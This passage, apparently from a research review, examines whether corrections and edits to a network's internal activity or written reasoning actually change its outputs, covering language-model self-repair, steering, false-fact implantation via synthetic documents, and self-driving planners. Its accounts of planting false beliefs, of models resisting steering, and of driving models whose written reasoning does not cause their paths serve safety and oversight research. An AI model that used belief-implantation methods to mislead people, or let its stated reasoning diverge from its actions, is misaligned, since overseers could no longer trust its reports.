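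They also tested edits that corrected the model's reading of a sentence. In "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?", the singular verb shows that the answer is the cabinet. Inserting the correct structure at the fourth layer improved the model's answers on 288 such questions without retraining, and edits made using probes with more dropout usually helped more. The probes with the most dropout did worse when the edits were largest, possibly because the edited activity no longer resembled that of any real sentence.

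For the two models that classified whether one sentence follows from another, no edit changed the output probabilities by more than one percentage point, apparently because their answers did not depend on sentence structure. They gave the same answer for every ambiguous sentence.

### Later components that compensate

Editing the right copy may still have less effect than expected, because later components can partly cancel the edit. Researchers found this effect, called self-repair, through ablation, which means removing a component's output or replacing it with an uninformative value. The damage was often smaller than the component's contribution.

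*The Hydra Effect* measured how later layers compensate for a disrupted layer in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, as it completed factual statements. The researchers replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between words, with its output for other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer, and some late layers that normally reduce the leading answer's score reduced it less. When the replaced layer was near the middle of the network, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score. DeepMind had trained this model without randomly switching off parts of it, which an earlier theory had proposed as the reason models develop backups.

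Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, which are small units within an attention layer and unrelated to the output heads of a driving network. They defined

self-repair = change in the right answer's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If an attention head contributes 0.5 to the right answer's score and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair appeared in experiments on several families of models, but the amount varied greatly from one prompt to the next, and removing a head sometimes raised the right answer's score.

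Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup. Before producing its output, the network divides its activity by the activity's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activity smaller, so the division enlarges whatever remains. Suppose the right answer has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and the remaining activity grows by 2%. The new score is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, so removing the head lowers the score by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling.

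Some of the recovery also comes from weaker suppression. In one small circuit of the language model GPT-2 Small, *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the repair to two attention heads that normally lower the score of the word the model is about to copy. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures the sources separately in the larger GPT-2 XL. After ten heads that retrieve information were removed, the model recovered 0.97 points of score, including 0.51 from other components and 0.32 from weaker suppression. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports compensation in an image model as well, where it depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

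The word "repair" suggests that something switches on after damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components are active all the time. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to different values and measured how much each later component then supported the original verdict. For most components, the result was close to a straight line:

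contribution = baseline + slope × dose

The dose is +1 at the core neurons' normal value, −1 at their value for the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. A component with a baseline of 0 and a slope of −0.5 normally opposes the verdict by 0.5. A full override of the core neurons changes the dose to −1, so the component then supports the original verdict by 0.5, although its baseline and slope have not changed. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues chose components linked to words such as "true" and "lie", so these proportions may differ in the rest of the network.

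The core neurons were the ones that mattered most. Setting them to their opposite values reduced the average margin for the original verdict by 53% to 57%, so that verdict was still ahead on average.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that during ordinary operation, many layers in five of seven families of language models partly reversed what the previous layer had added. Doubling the earlier layer's contribution strengthened the reversal. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is why people who edit a model's activity often need to make very large changes, though they did not test the idea.

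### Training a new fact into the model

All of these edits are temporary. Further training could instead change how the model computes its answers, including any copies of the old information. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, a study from a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic, compared three ways of giving a language model a false fact:

| Method | What it changes | Use in indirect reasoning | Resistance to challenge |
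|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The instructions the model reads | Mostly passed | Failed |
| AlphaEdit | Selected weights, one short claim at a time | Failed | Failed |
| Training on synthetic documents | Weights, through further training | Mostly passed | Mostly passed |

The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, and the 24 facts ranged from plausible news to an inverse-cube law of gravity. For the document method, a language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts that assumed the fact was true. The researchers then trained the main model on these texts mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

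Slocum and colleagues tested false facts, including the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. A direct question would show only that a model could repeat the claim, so they asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models that had read the false fact in a prompt or learned it from documents usually gave answers consistent with it. Editing with AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a fact without its consequences, much as changing one copy of a fact leaves the other copies unchanged.

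The prompted models often stopped asserting the fact when told to reason from first principles or when a second model argued against it. Most document-trained models kept asserting it, except when it was very implausible. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

The models also retained some internal evidence that the implanted facts were false. Ordinary truth probes classified these facts as true after either prompting or document training. But when Slocum and colleagues included some implanted facts in a probe's training examples, it could recognise all the other false implants except several plausible news events.

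The forum post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes to test whether training a model on documents shifts related beliefs. After training on false baking advice, the average probability the probe assigned to the advice rose by 0.53 in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and by 0.38 in an 8-billion-parameter one. For 20 related statements, it rose by 0.27 in the smaller model and fell by 0.02 in the larger. The smaller model's beliefs on unrelated subjects also changed. After training on a different false claim, that the results of mathematical expressions depend on location, the probability for related statements rose by 0.16 in the larger model. These figures come from small sets of statements, and from a probe rather than the models' answers.

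Document training could not replace an override in a moving car. It requires tens of thousands of texts and changes the model's response to every later input, whereas a correction such as "that is a pedestrian" is true of one object in one scene.

### Steering a model's belief about its own answer

A temporary edit can still have a strong effect if it reaches the activity that later steps use. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) tested this with answers a model had just given. Asked to name a politician born in New York City, a model might answer "Hillary Clinton", although it correctly gives her birthplace when asked separately. The three models in the study retracted at most 26% of such wrong answers.

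Yang and Jia trained probes on unrelated trivia to predict from the model's activity whether an answer was correct. These probes predicted retraction much better than they predicted actual correctness. To test whether the model's belief about its answer's correctness caused the retraction, they steered that belief at the end of the answer by adding or subtracting a direction, as in the Othello edits. The direction was the average activity after correct trivia answers minus the average after incorrect ones. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they made this change at layers 6 to 14. Across the three models, subtracting the direction raised the retraction rate above 70%, and adding it reduced the rate almost to zero.

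The outputs changed in the direction that the new belief implied, but they did not become more reliable. In one test on the Llama model, Yang and Jia added "is" after each answer so that the model had to continue. With negative steering, it retracted 97% of the wrong answers, but only 50% of its retractions were justified. Since about half of the answers were right, the model was retracting nearly all of them, right or wrong. Steering is therefore a correction only when the person applying it already knows that the answer is wrong. In a set of mathematics problems where Yang and Jia knew the exact point of each mistake, steering at that point led the model to the right final answer 20% of the time.

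Training the Llama model on examples of justified retractions had a more selective effect. On the birthplace questions, it raised the share of wrong answers retracted from 26% to 85%, and 78% of all retractions were justified. The model's internal belief also matched the facts more closely after training.

The steered belief affected retraction by at least two routes. Without steering, Llama ended its reply immediately after the answer in 74% of the birthplace cases. Negative steering reduced this to 0.2%, and the model instead added details that could expose the mistake. The test with "is" prevented the model from stopping there, but steering still worked.

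To find the remaining route, Yang and Jia copied parts of the steered model's activity into an unsteered run. Without this copying, the unsteered model retracted 57% of the wrong answers. Copying some of the attention weights, which determine how much the next words draw on the answer, raised this only to 59%. Copying the value vectors, which determine what information they draw from it, raised it to 98%. On questions about celebrities' children, copying the value vectors raised the retraction rate from 14% to 56%, but full steering raised it to 82%, so part of the effect must have come through another route.

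A model can also undo an override through the text it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B away from the subject of a question. In 3.8% of cases, the model interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject while the steering was still active. McKenzie and colleagues note that this could block both malicious and helpful edits.

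### How the patching method affects the result

Patching means copying activity from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes replacing a value with zero, its average over a dataset, or its value for another input. These choices can lead to different conclusions about the same component.

Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones. Setting it to zero to remove this information may instead make later layers respond as if to a stronger sign of "false" than any false statement would produce, because zero is further from 5 than 3 is. The neutral value is 4, midway between the two. Ahmad and colleagues make this objection to much of the earlier work on self-repair, which did not control how far each replacement moved the signal.

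Adding information to one copy and removing it from one copy can also give opposite results. Suppose a network stores three copies of a belief, each 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 otherwise, and brakes if their sum exceeds 0.5. If all three are 0, changing any one to 1 makes the network brake, so each copy appears to control braking. If all three are 1, changing any one to 0 has no effect, so each copy appears irrelevant. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version of this result for an idealised network. In the three-copy network, a monitor could add a missed pedestrian by changing one copy but would have to change all three to remove a pedestrian who isn't there.

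The patching method can change which route the network uses. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, to solve additions such as 111 + 435. They changed a number in one written step, for instance from "511 + 30" to "611 + 30", and checked whether the model continued with 641 or the original 541.

The model followed the changed number in 21.1% of cases. When Kang and colleagues repeated the test while forcing the model to use attention weights recorded from other, unedited problems, the figure rose to 73.3%. With weights recorded from edited problems, it was 14.7%, so fixing the weights did not by itself cause the increase. The model apparently relies on the written number in normal use but shifts its attention elsewhere when the number conflicts with the rest of the calculation. When they edited the model's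 internal activity instead of the text, the model mostly followed the change only if they made it between layers 5 and 19.

The 73.3% figure is closer to how much the model uses the step when nothing conflicts with it, while the 21.1% figure is how often the model follows a changed step when everything else is free to respond. A monitor correcting a live system is usually in the second situation. Kang and colleagues inserted only false numbers, so the model reached the right sum by ignoring them. But if the other copies still contain the original mistake, a true correction also conflicts with them, and the same shift in attention could then preserve the mistake.

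## Driving networks whose planner reads shared features

A language model's internal copies are hard to find, but in many driving networks the route around a correction is part of the published design. These networks first combine images from several cameras facing different directions into a grid that represents the ground around the car as seen from above. Each cell holds a list of learned numbers, called bird's-eye-view features. These numbers may indicate that something tall is standing there, but no single number has to mean "pedestrian".

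Perception heads turn the grid into readable outputs, such as boxes around vehicles, a map of lanes, or an occupancy map of the cells that other road users cover now or will cover soon. A head collects information from the grid using queries, which are also lists of learned numbers. In an object detector, each query comes to describe one object, and a final step converts it into a box and a class. A planner can take its information from the grid, the queries or the finished outputs, and this choice largely determines which corrections can reach it.

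### One deleted obstacle in four designs

In *PARA-Drive* (2024), Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues compared their own network with OccNet, UniAD and VAD, three research networks from 2023. Suppose that in each network a reflection on a wet road makes the detection head report a stopped car, and a monitor correctly determines that the lane is empty and deletes the car's bounding box. Weng and colleagues did not test this override, so its effects here are deduced from their description of the wiring.

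OccNet's planner uses the occupancy map, a finished perception output, so the monitor can change the plan by correcting that map. The phantom car probably fills some of the map's cells. If the monitor deletes the phantom's box but leaves those cells filled, the self-driving car may still brake.

UniAD's planner reads the grid and queries from a motion head that forecasts where other road users will go. Deleting the finished box changes neither. The motion head takes the boxes and queries of tracked objects as input, so if the monitor removed the phantom before that step, the phantom would disappear from the motion queries, but the grid would still contain whatever had triggered the detection.

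UniAD also has an optimiser that bends the finished path away from occupied cells in the occupancy map. A monitor can add a missed pedestrian by filling the right cells, which can push the path aside. This is much less useful for removing a phantom, because clearing the cells stops the optimiser from avoiding them, but the network may already have planned to stop.

VAD's planner reads hidden queries from the perception heads and does not use an occupancy map, so deleting the box should have no effect. PARA-Drive's planner reads only the grid and information about the car itself, including a command such as "turn left". The perception heads run in parallel and send nothing to the planner. Deleting the box in PARA-Drive would almost certainly have no effect, because the planner produces the same path even when the detection head is switched off.

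### Why heads that are switched off still help

Weng and colleagues developed PARA-Drive by removing connections from UniAD. They tested each version on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, by comparing its planned path for the next three seconds with the human driver's. The test is open-loop, meaning the car never carries out the plan, so its mistakes cannot build up. Removing the optimiser and a link from the map head to the motion head reduced the average distance from the human path from 0.83 to 0.53 metres, and the collision rate from 0.40% to 0.13%.

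They also took the grid away from the planner and gave it one perception result at a time, in either finished or hidden form.

| What the planner reads, besides the command | Distance from human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.66 m | 5.88% |
| Boxes from the motion head | 1.10 m | 0.97% |
| Motion queries | 0.54 m | 0.14% |
| Finished lane map | 1.59 m | 1.22% |
| Map queries | 0.58 m | 0.20% |
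| Finished occupancy map | 3.26 m | 1.85% |
| Occupancy queries | 0.78 m | 0.38% |

The hidden form was far better in every pair. The map queries did surprisingly well, given that a lane map shows neither traffic nor the car's own speed. The map queries probably carry some of that information anyway, much as a concept's score can leak information about the answer. If so, a monitor that removed a phantom from the object queries might still leave traces of it in the map queries.

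Once the planner could read the grid, it needed none of these other inputs. With the perception heads switched off, PARA-Drive ran 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. Weng and colleagues suggest running the heads only when someone needs them for a safety check or a display.

The heads were still necessary during training. When Weng and colleagues trained a planner that read only the grid, leaving out the occupancy task raised the collision rate from 0.20% to 0.64%, and leaving out the motion task raised it to 0.60%. Leaving out the map task did not increase collisions, but it raised the share of planned positions outside the correct lane from 1.20% to 3.03%.

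This happens because training adjusts the shared features to reduce the errors of every head. The planner is trained to match a single human path per scene, which a network could do without encoding where everything is. Training on object and lane labels encourages the features to record the positions of objects and lanes, and the planner then reads them from the grid. The detection head therefore influences the plan only through its effect on the features during training.

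### Planning from the car's own speed

Even a correction to the grid may have little effect if the planner hardly uses the grid. The network AD-MLP had matched leading planners on nuScenes without cameras, using only the car's past path and its ego status (its speed, acceleration and turning). Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the past path as well. Their small network's plans still averaged 0.35 metres from the human path, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 0.46 for UniAD when those planners also received ego status. In 73.9% of nuScenes the car is driving straight, so continuing at the same speed is usually a good plan.

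They then gave VAD blank images. Its detection score fell from 45.5 to 0, but the average distance from the human path rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they restored the images and halved the speed that the planner received, the distance rose to 3.19 metres.

Blank images remove every obstacle at once. If that changes the average error by only 9 centimetres, correcting one obstacle is unlikely to change the plan much in most of these scenes. However, the average is a poor guide to the few scenes where an obstacle is in the way. The collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54% with blank images, so the planner made some use of the cameras.

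This shortcut works less well on harder tests. On 686 moments when the command was something other than to keep going forward, Weng and colleagues measured a collision rate of 0.94% for AD-MLP and 0.05% for a version of PARA-Drive that also received ego status. *DriveTransformer* (Jia, You and colleagues, 2025) reports results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in which a simulated car carries out its plans on 220 short routes. UniAD successfully completed 16% of the routes and AD-MLP none. A planner that does well on nuScenes may therefore be ignoring obstacles, whereas doing well in closed loop requires responding to at least some of them.

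### Changing the planner's inputs while the car drives

The closest closed-loop test of deleting an obstacle comes from a separate team, Li, Li and colleagues (2024). In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, they built DriveInsight, a network whose planner reads both the grid and explicit information about obstacles, lanes and traffic lights. They set one input at a time to zero while the network drove in a simulator. The driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences, and a perfect score is 100.

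| Input set to zero | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.30 |
| Obstacle list | 94.86 |
| Lane map | 94.55 |
| Current speed | 88.61 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | 51.66 |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 |
| Detailed route | 20.64 |

The obstacle list and the traffic-light input were both directly connected to the planner. Emptying the obstacle list made almost no difference, but when the researchers changed a green light to red in the traffic-light input, the car braked before the stop line.

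They suggest that the planner could ignore the lane map because the grid already contained enough information about the road. The same could be true of obstacles. A traffic light's colour is probably harder to recover from a view from above, so the planner had to learn to use the label. If this is right, a direct connection between label and planner is not enough, and correcting a label changes the planner's output when the planner has no other good source for the same fact. DriveInsight would then resemble the feature-driven car in the opening example in how it handles obstacles.

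The experiment differs from a real correction in some ways. The obstacle list came from the simulator and was always accurate, so the planner may have learned to rely on it more than it would on a real detector's output. Training also hid some inputs at random, which favors a planner that can drive without them. Finally, the experiment emptied a correct list, while a real correction may delete a phantom obstacle that also appears in the features.

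*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) corrected the network's hidden activity instead. When a probe showed that the network had misread a surrounding vehicle, the researchers added the direction for the correct reading to it, as in the Othello edits. In some examples, the plan changed from a collision course to a safer path.

How a network responded to edits depended on how it had been trained. One trained by behaviour cloning, which means copying recorded driving, responded more reliably to edits that called for slowing down or changing route than to those that called for speeding up. This is a drawback when correcting a phantom obstacle, because the right response is usually to stop braking.

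### Masked features and restored links

In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) started from PARA-Drive's wiring and tested their versions on Bench2Drive. They prevented the planner from reading the outer 20% of the grid on the left and on the right. Masking a trained network this way, without retraining, raised its driving score from 66.86 to 71.79. Training with the mask and with each block of 4 × 4 cells merged into one raised the score to 82.62, but merging blocks of 5 × 5 lowered it to 66.44.

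Without these limits, the planner gave a lot of weight to distant cells that were often irrelevant. Holtz and colleagues suspect that it had memorised landmarks from its training routes. An open-loop test would not have revealed the problem, since the planned path's average error was 1.45 metres for the original network and 1.43 metres for the version with 4 × 4 blocks. The masking result is encouraging for monitors because it shows that changing the features can change the driving without retraining. But if a planner responds to unrelated cells, erasing a phantom from the cells where it appears may not be enough.

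The same study weakens the case for training many perception heads. Holtz and colleagues kept object detection as the only perception task because the others had not clearly improved closed-loop driving in early tests. Their final network, BevAD, scored 88.11.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, did the opposite of PARA-Drive by adding direct links from UniAD's map, tracking and occupancy heads to its planner. These links carry queries, so deleting a finished box would still not affect the planner. The team then removed heads and tested the network in a simulator that kept applying the car's previous controls while the network computed.

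Removing the motion head lowered the driving score from 30.69 to 28.81, and removing the occupancy head raised it to 35.89. Removing both lowered it to 17.24, so each head seems to partly compensate for the other's loss. This resembles the backup copies in language models and suggests that correcting only one head's queries could leave the same mistake in the other head's queries.

UniAD improved without the occupancy head because it ran faster. Its optimiser, the only part of the system that acts on a readable map of obstacles, runs only when that head detects a possible collision. Each run can take more than 150 milliseconds, which delays the car's response.

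In Jia and colleagues' DriveTransformer, queries for planning, objects and the map exchange information at every layer, and all of them also read the camera features directly. On ten test routes, removing the exchange between queries reduced the driving score from 60.45 to 52.37. The network also predicts each object's position and class after every layer and feeds these predictions into the next layer, where they help determine how strongly the planner attends to each object. The information the planner takes from an object still comes from that object's query.

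This limits how readable predictions can affect the plan. If a monitor changed a phantom's position or class in an early layer, the planner might attend to it less, but a change after the last layer would come too late to affect the plan. Jia and colleagues did not test either change. The network in *Perception in Plan* (2025) plans in steps and examines the scene again at each one, so a monitor would probably have to repeat its correction every time.

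### Planners without perception labels

Some recent planners have no detection output to correct. In *GGDriver*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network without boxes, maps or other perception labels. The network proposes 64 paths, finds the parts of the camera images each path would pass through, and uses the details there to refine and rank the paths. Sun, Li and colleagues argue that perception labels are expensive, tie a network to one dataset's sensors and categories, and shape the features around what annotators chose to mark, which may not be what the planner needs.

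On NAVSIM, an open-loop test that scores plans for safety and progress in real recorded scenes, GGDriver scored 94.2, compared with 86.6 for BevAD and 94.8 for human drivers. On Bench2Drive, BevAD scored higher, with 88.11 to GGDriver's 72.18. The two networks differed in their cameras, training data and many other ways, so the scores don't show whether perception labels help. To correct such a network's representation of an obstacle, someone would first have to find that representation with a probe. Otherwise, a monitor can only reject or replace the planned path.

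### Readable outputs or rich features

The main argument for letting planners read hidden features is that a detector's output leaves out information. If a detector reports only objects with an estimated probability of at least 50%, it omits a possible pedestrian at 40%, but a planner that reads the features can still slow down. The table of planner inputs from Weng and colleagues supports this argument, since planning from boxes led to about seven times as many collisions as planning from motion queries.

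That comparison was somewhat unfair to readable outputs, though, because the planner received only one kind of output in each row. The planner with boxes, for example, had no lane map. Weng and colleagues did not test boxes, lanes and occupancy together without the grid. A combined interface that also included the detector's uncertainty might lose much less. They also ran the comparison only in open loop.

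A planner does not always benefit from more information. BevAD improved when its planner could read less of the grid, and GGDriver scored 94.2 when each path used only the image regions along it, compared with 90.15 when each path used all of them. In both cases the planner still received a list of unlabelled numbers, so these results favour smaller interfaces but do not show that human-readable ones would work as well.

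People can check a readable interface and know what a change to it means. Weng and colleagues say that PARA-Drive stays interpretable because its perception heads can still run alongside the planner. These heads help people notice poor features, for instance when the detector misses a person whom another sensor has found. But a parallel head, like a probe, does not show that the planner uses the information. A monitor could reasonably use such a head to decide when to warn the driver or stop the car, but not to correct the plan.

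To make corrections work, designers could remove the planner's access to the feature grid and accept some loss of accuracy. They could also keep the grid and train the planner on corrections, as Espinosa Zarlenga did with image classifiers. For driving, this would mean collecting scenes where the detector was wrong, correcting the obstacle list while leaving the features unchanged, and training the planner to produce the path that suits the corrected list. DriveInsight's training did little to teach its planner this, because the obstacle list and the features rarely conflicted.

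## Replacing the written reasoning of driving models

Vision-language-action models such as Alpamayo 1.5 generate written reasoning before they plan a path. Rewriting a mistaken sentence is much easier than finding the right numbers in a feature grid, but it changes the driving only if the path depends on the text.

### How the model produces the text and the path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a model that works through one long sequence:

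camera images → the car's recent motion → written reasoning → path

The model processes the images, the motion and the text as a sequence in which each item can depend on everything before it. It writes the text piece by piece, and a separate generator then produces a path for about six seconds of driving. The generator starts from random numbers and refines them into the path, using the internal activity that the model stored while processing the sequence.

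Let o stand for the images and motion, z for the text and a for the path. Then

P(a, z | o) = P(z | o) × P(a | z, o)

The last factor, P(a | z, o), is conditioned on o (the images, speed and history) as well as the text z. If o alone predicts the path well enough, training can make this factor almost the same for every z. The text then has little effect on the path, even though the model writes it first.

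The written reasoning can also be replaced in ORION, a research model from 2025. ORION answers three questions in turn, describing the scene, listing the important objects and stating a driving decision. A language model then processes the image features together with all three answers, and a path generator uses the result.

### Models that plan from speed and history

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a driving model's planned path depends on its written reasoning. They built DriveMind, a collection of about 50,000 scenes from recorded real drives. Each scene has camera images, the car's speed, its recent positions, its navigation goal, a written analysis, and the path the human driver took. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the analyses with access to the driver's future path. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to produce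 both the analysis and the path.

They changed or removed one part at a time and scored the three-second plans out of 100. For some tests they altered the finished model's inputs or text, and for others they trained a new model without that part.

| Change | Made to | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Stated decision replaced with an incompatible one | Finished model | 92.39 | 92.17 |
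| Images replaced with a contradictory scene | Finished model | 92.36 | 92.27 |
| No written reasoning | New model | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No images and no written reasoning | New model | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| No speed, history or navigation | New model | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Song and colleagues let the model write its analysis, replaced the decision with one from a different scene, and then let the model generate the path. They did not change the rest of the analysis, so it may still have partly supported the original path.

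The open-loop score is also too coarse to detect a small response. A plan loses marks for position only if its average error exceeds 8 metres, or if it strays more than 6 metres from the human path in over 30% of the moments tested. Slowing by 1 m/s² for three seconds moves the car's final position by ½ × 1 × 3² = 4.5 metres, which usually wouldn't lower the score. The closed-loop result is more convincing because small changes add up in closed-loop tests.

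The drop to 54.56 is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a planner that followed its text perfectly would need the car's speed to predict where the car will be in three seconds. The result from the model without images is stronger evidence, since that model matched the full model with no visual information about obstacles. Planners tested on nuScenes could rely on the car's own speed in much the same way.

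In another test, Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, but left the images and current speed unchanged. Both a further-trained version of their model and OmniDrive, a driving model trained partly on "what if" questions, reversed the direction of the planned manoeuvre. In every output the researchers inspected from their own model, the text still gave reasons for the original direction, for instance a left turn, while the planned path turned right.

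The models also overreacted to small errors in the stated speed. When Song and colleagues added a false sideways velocity equal to 10% of the car's speed, the end of their model's path moved by 5.89 metres on average, about twice as far as the false velocity alone would have carried the car. In one scene at a red light, the model correctly wrote that the car should stay put, but its path swerved sideways.

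### Reinforcement learning that did not restore the link

Song and colleagues then tried to connect the text to the path with reinforcement learning. For each scene, the model generated eight outputs, and training favoured those with above-average rewards for accurate positions, accurate speeds and the required format. The open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.25, and the resulting model later failed the mirrored-history test.

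They also applied reinforcement learning to the original language model without first training it on driving examples. The resulting model scored 77.84 with speed, history and navigation, but only 27.84 without them, below the untrained model's 31.50. In another attempt, they rewarded the model for mentioning relevant visible things in its text, such as traffic lights and nearby pedestrians. It learned to mention more than 70% of them, but the false sideways velocity still moved its path by 5.77 metres.

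None of these rewards depended on whether the path matched the text. A model could earn all of them by describing the scene accurately and planning the path from the car's speed and history. Song and colleagues' experiments indicate that rewarding good text and good paths separately was not enough to connect the two, but they don't establish the paper's broader conclusion that the disconnect is fundamental to current training methods.

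### Text that agrees with the path without causing it

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the driving simulator CARLA to test whether the text written by ORION and two versions of Alpamayo agreed with the models' plans, and whether it caused them. To measure agreement, they checked whether the speed change the text called for was compatible with the one the model planned. ORION's text and plan agreed on 74% to 100% of the road, depending on the scenario and the distance to the obstacle or signal. For Alpamayo 1.5, the range was 13% to 100%.

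They then replaced the text while holding every other input constant. Replacing the text might disturb the model whatever the new text contains, so as a control they also replaced the model's text with an identical copy. Alpamayo's planned paths stayed exactly the same, and ORION's differed by less than 2 millimetres. Any larger change in the other tests therefore came from the content of the new text.

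These are ORION's results on an empty city street with a green light:

| Inserted text | Average change in planned distance over 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| Text that ORION wrote at a moment when it braked | −0.43 m |
| The same words, shuffled | −0.42 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane, so stop | +0.19 m |
| The light is red, so stop | +0.22 m |

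Shuffling the braking text destroyed its grammar and meaning but did not change its effect. The unshuffled text had recommended keeping the same speed, so its meaning gave no reason to brake. The pedestrian and red-light texts are stronger evidence, because they clearly called for stopping, yet ORION planned to travel further. When it carried out its plans, ORION averaged 8.17 m/s with the pedestrian text and 6.45 m/s with its own text.

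Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ORION's text and path agreed because both were based on the same images. At a red light, the model outputs "stop" and also brakes, but the word does not cause the braking. Rewriting the text breaks the agreement and changes the path arbitrarily.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found ORION similarly unresponsive when a question described a change to the scene, such as a light turning red, and asked for a new path. In 98.7% of cases, ORION's path was nearly the same as for the unchanged scene.

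### Braking for a car that is not there

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a sentence telling it to stop for a stationary car in the lane on the same empty street, the distance it planned to travel over the next two seconds fell by an average of 0.39 metres. A sentence about a pedestrian reduced the distance by 0.35 metres, and one about accelerating on a clear road increased it by 0.08 metres.

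These changes are small for a single plan, but they accumulate when the text stays in place. After 5.9 seconds of closed-loop driving, the car had travelled 20.1 metres less with the false obstacle in its text than with its own text. With the false pedestrian, the difference was 14.9 metres.

Those overrides were not corrections, since the road was empty. A test on a residential street came closer to a correction. Alpamayo 1.5 tended to get stuck there because it wrote about speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and it finished none of its four runs. When the researchers inserted the sentence about a clear road, which was true, it finished all four. The correction changed the path and improved the driving.

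Alpamayo 1.5's path matched its text less often than ORION's did, partly because of timing. Alpamayo 1.5 braked early and was already crawling well before it reached the obstacle, while its text still said to slow down, and the measure counted this as disagreement. A monitor designer who chose between the two models by agreement alone would have picked ORION, whose path did not follow the meaning of its text.

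### Writing "road is clear" in front of a real obstacle

Nguyen and colleagues also placed obstacles on the simulated road and repeatedly inserted text saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Alpamayo 1.5 had stopped every time when it used its own text.

| Obstacle | Runs in which the car hit it |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the centre | 3 of 4 |
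| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

They conclude that the outcome depends on visual salience, or how prominent the obstacle is in the images. The false text prevailed for obstacles of low salience, but the stopped car was prominent enough for the images to outweigh the text.

The results support that for the stopped car, but a person in the centre of the road is not a marginal obstacle, and the self-driving car still hit the person in three of four runs. The results for the two pedestrian positions differ by only one crash, which could be chance with so few runs. The test also cannot separate the effect of an obstacle's size from that of its type, because a car is larger than a person and may also have been a more common reason to stop in the training data.

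This suggests that a monitor can add a missed obstacle more easily than it can delete a phantom one. There was no strong visual evidence against the inserted car, and little for the imaginary speed bumps. A reflection that looks convincingly like a stopped car might keep the car braking even after a monitor has correctly written that the road is clear. A monitor that wrongly deletes a pedestrian could cause a crash that the model would otherwise have avoided. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because a path that follows the text also follows its mistakes.

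NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on recordings of real roads, but all of these Alpamayo results come from CARLA, whose computer-generated images look different. If the models recognise less in such images, the text has more influence than it would on a real road. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effect sizes as upper bounds but expect the directions to hold. On real images, a pedestrian might well influence the models more than the false text does. ORION was trained in CARLA, so this limitation does not apply to it.

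Chembu and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5 on a real scene in which a car was accelerating through a green light. They gave the model five contradictory texts, including an emergency stop for a red light and turns in both directions, but its path stayed essentially the same. The path also stayed the same when they hid both the images and the car's recent motion, which is when the text should have mattered most, so familiar images probably don't explain the result. Because no text changed the path in any condition, the test cannot show whether the model ignores its text or the replacement text never reached the path generator.

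Cercola and colleagues found that swapping Alpamayo 1.5's text moved its path less than changing its other inputs did, which places their result between these two. So the text probably affects the path, but how strongly it does so on real roads is unsettled.

### How the training of Alpamayo R1 and 1.5 differed

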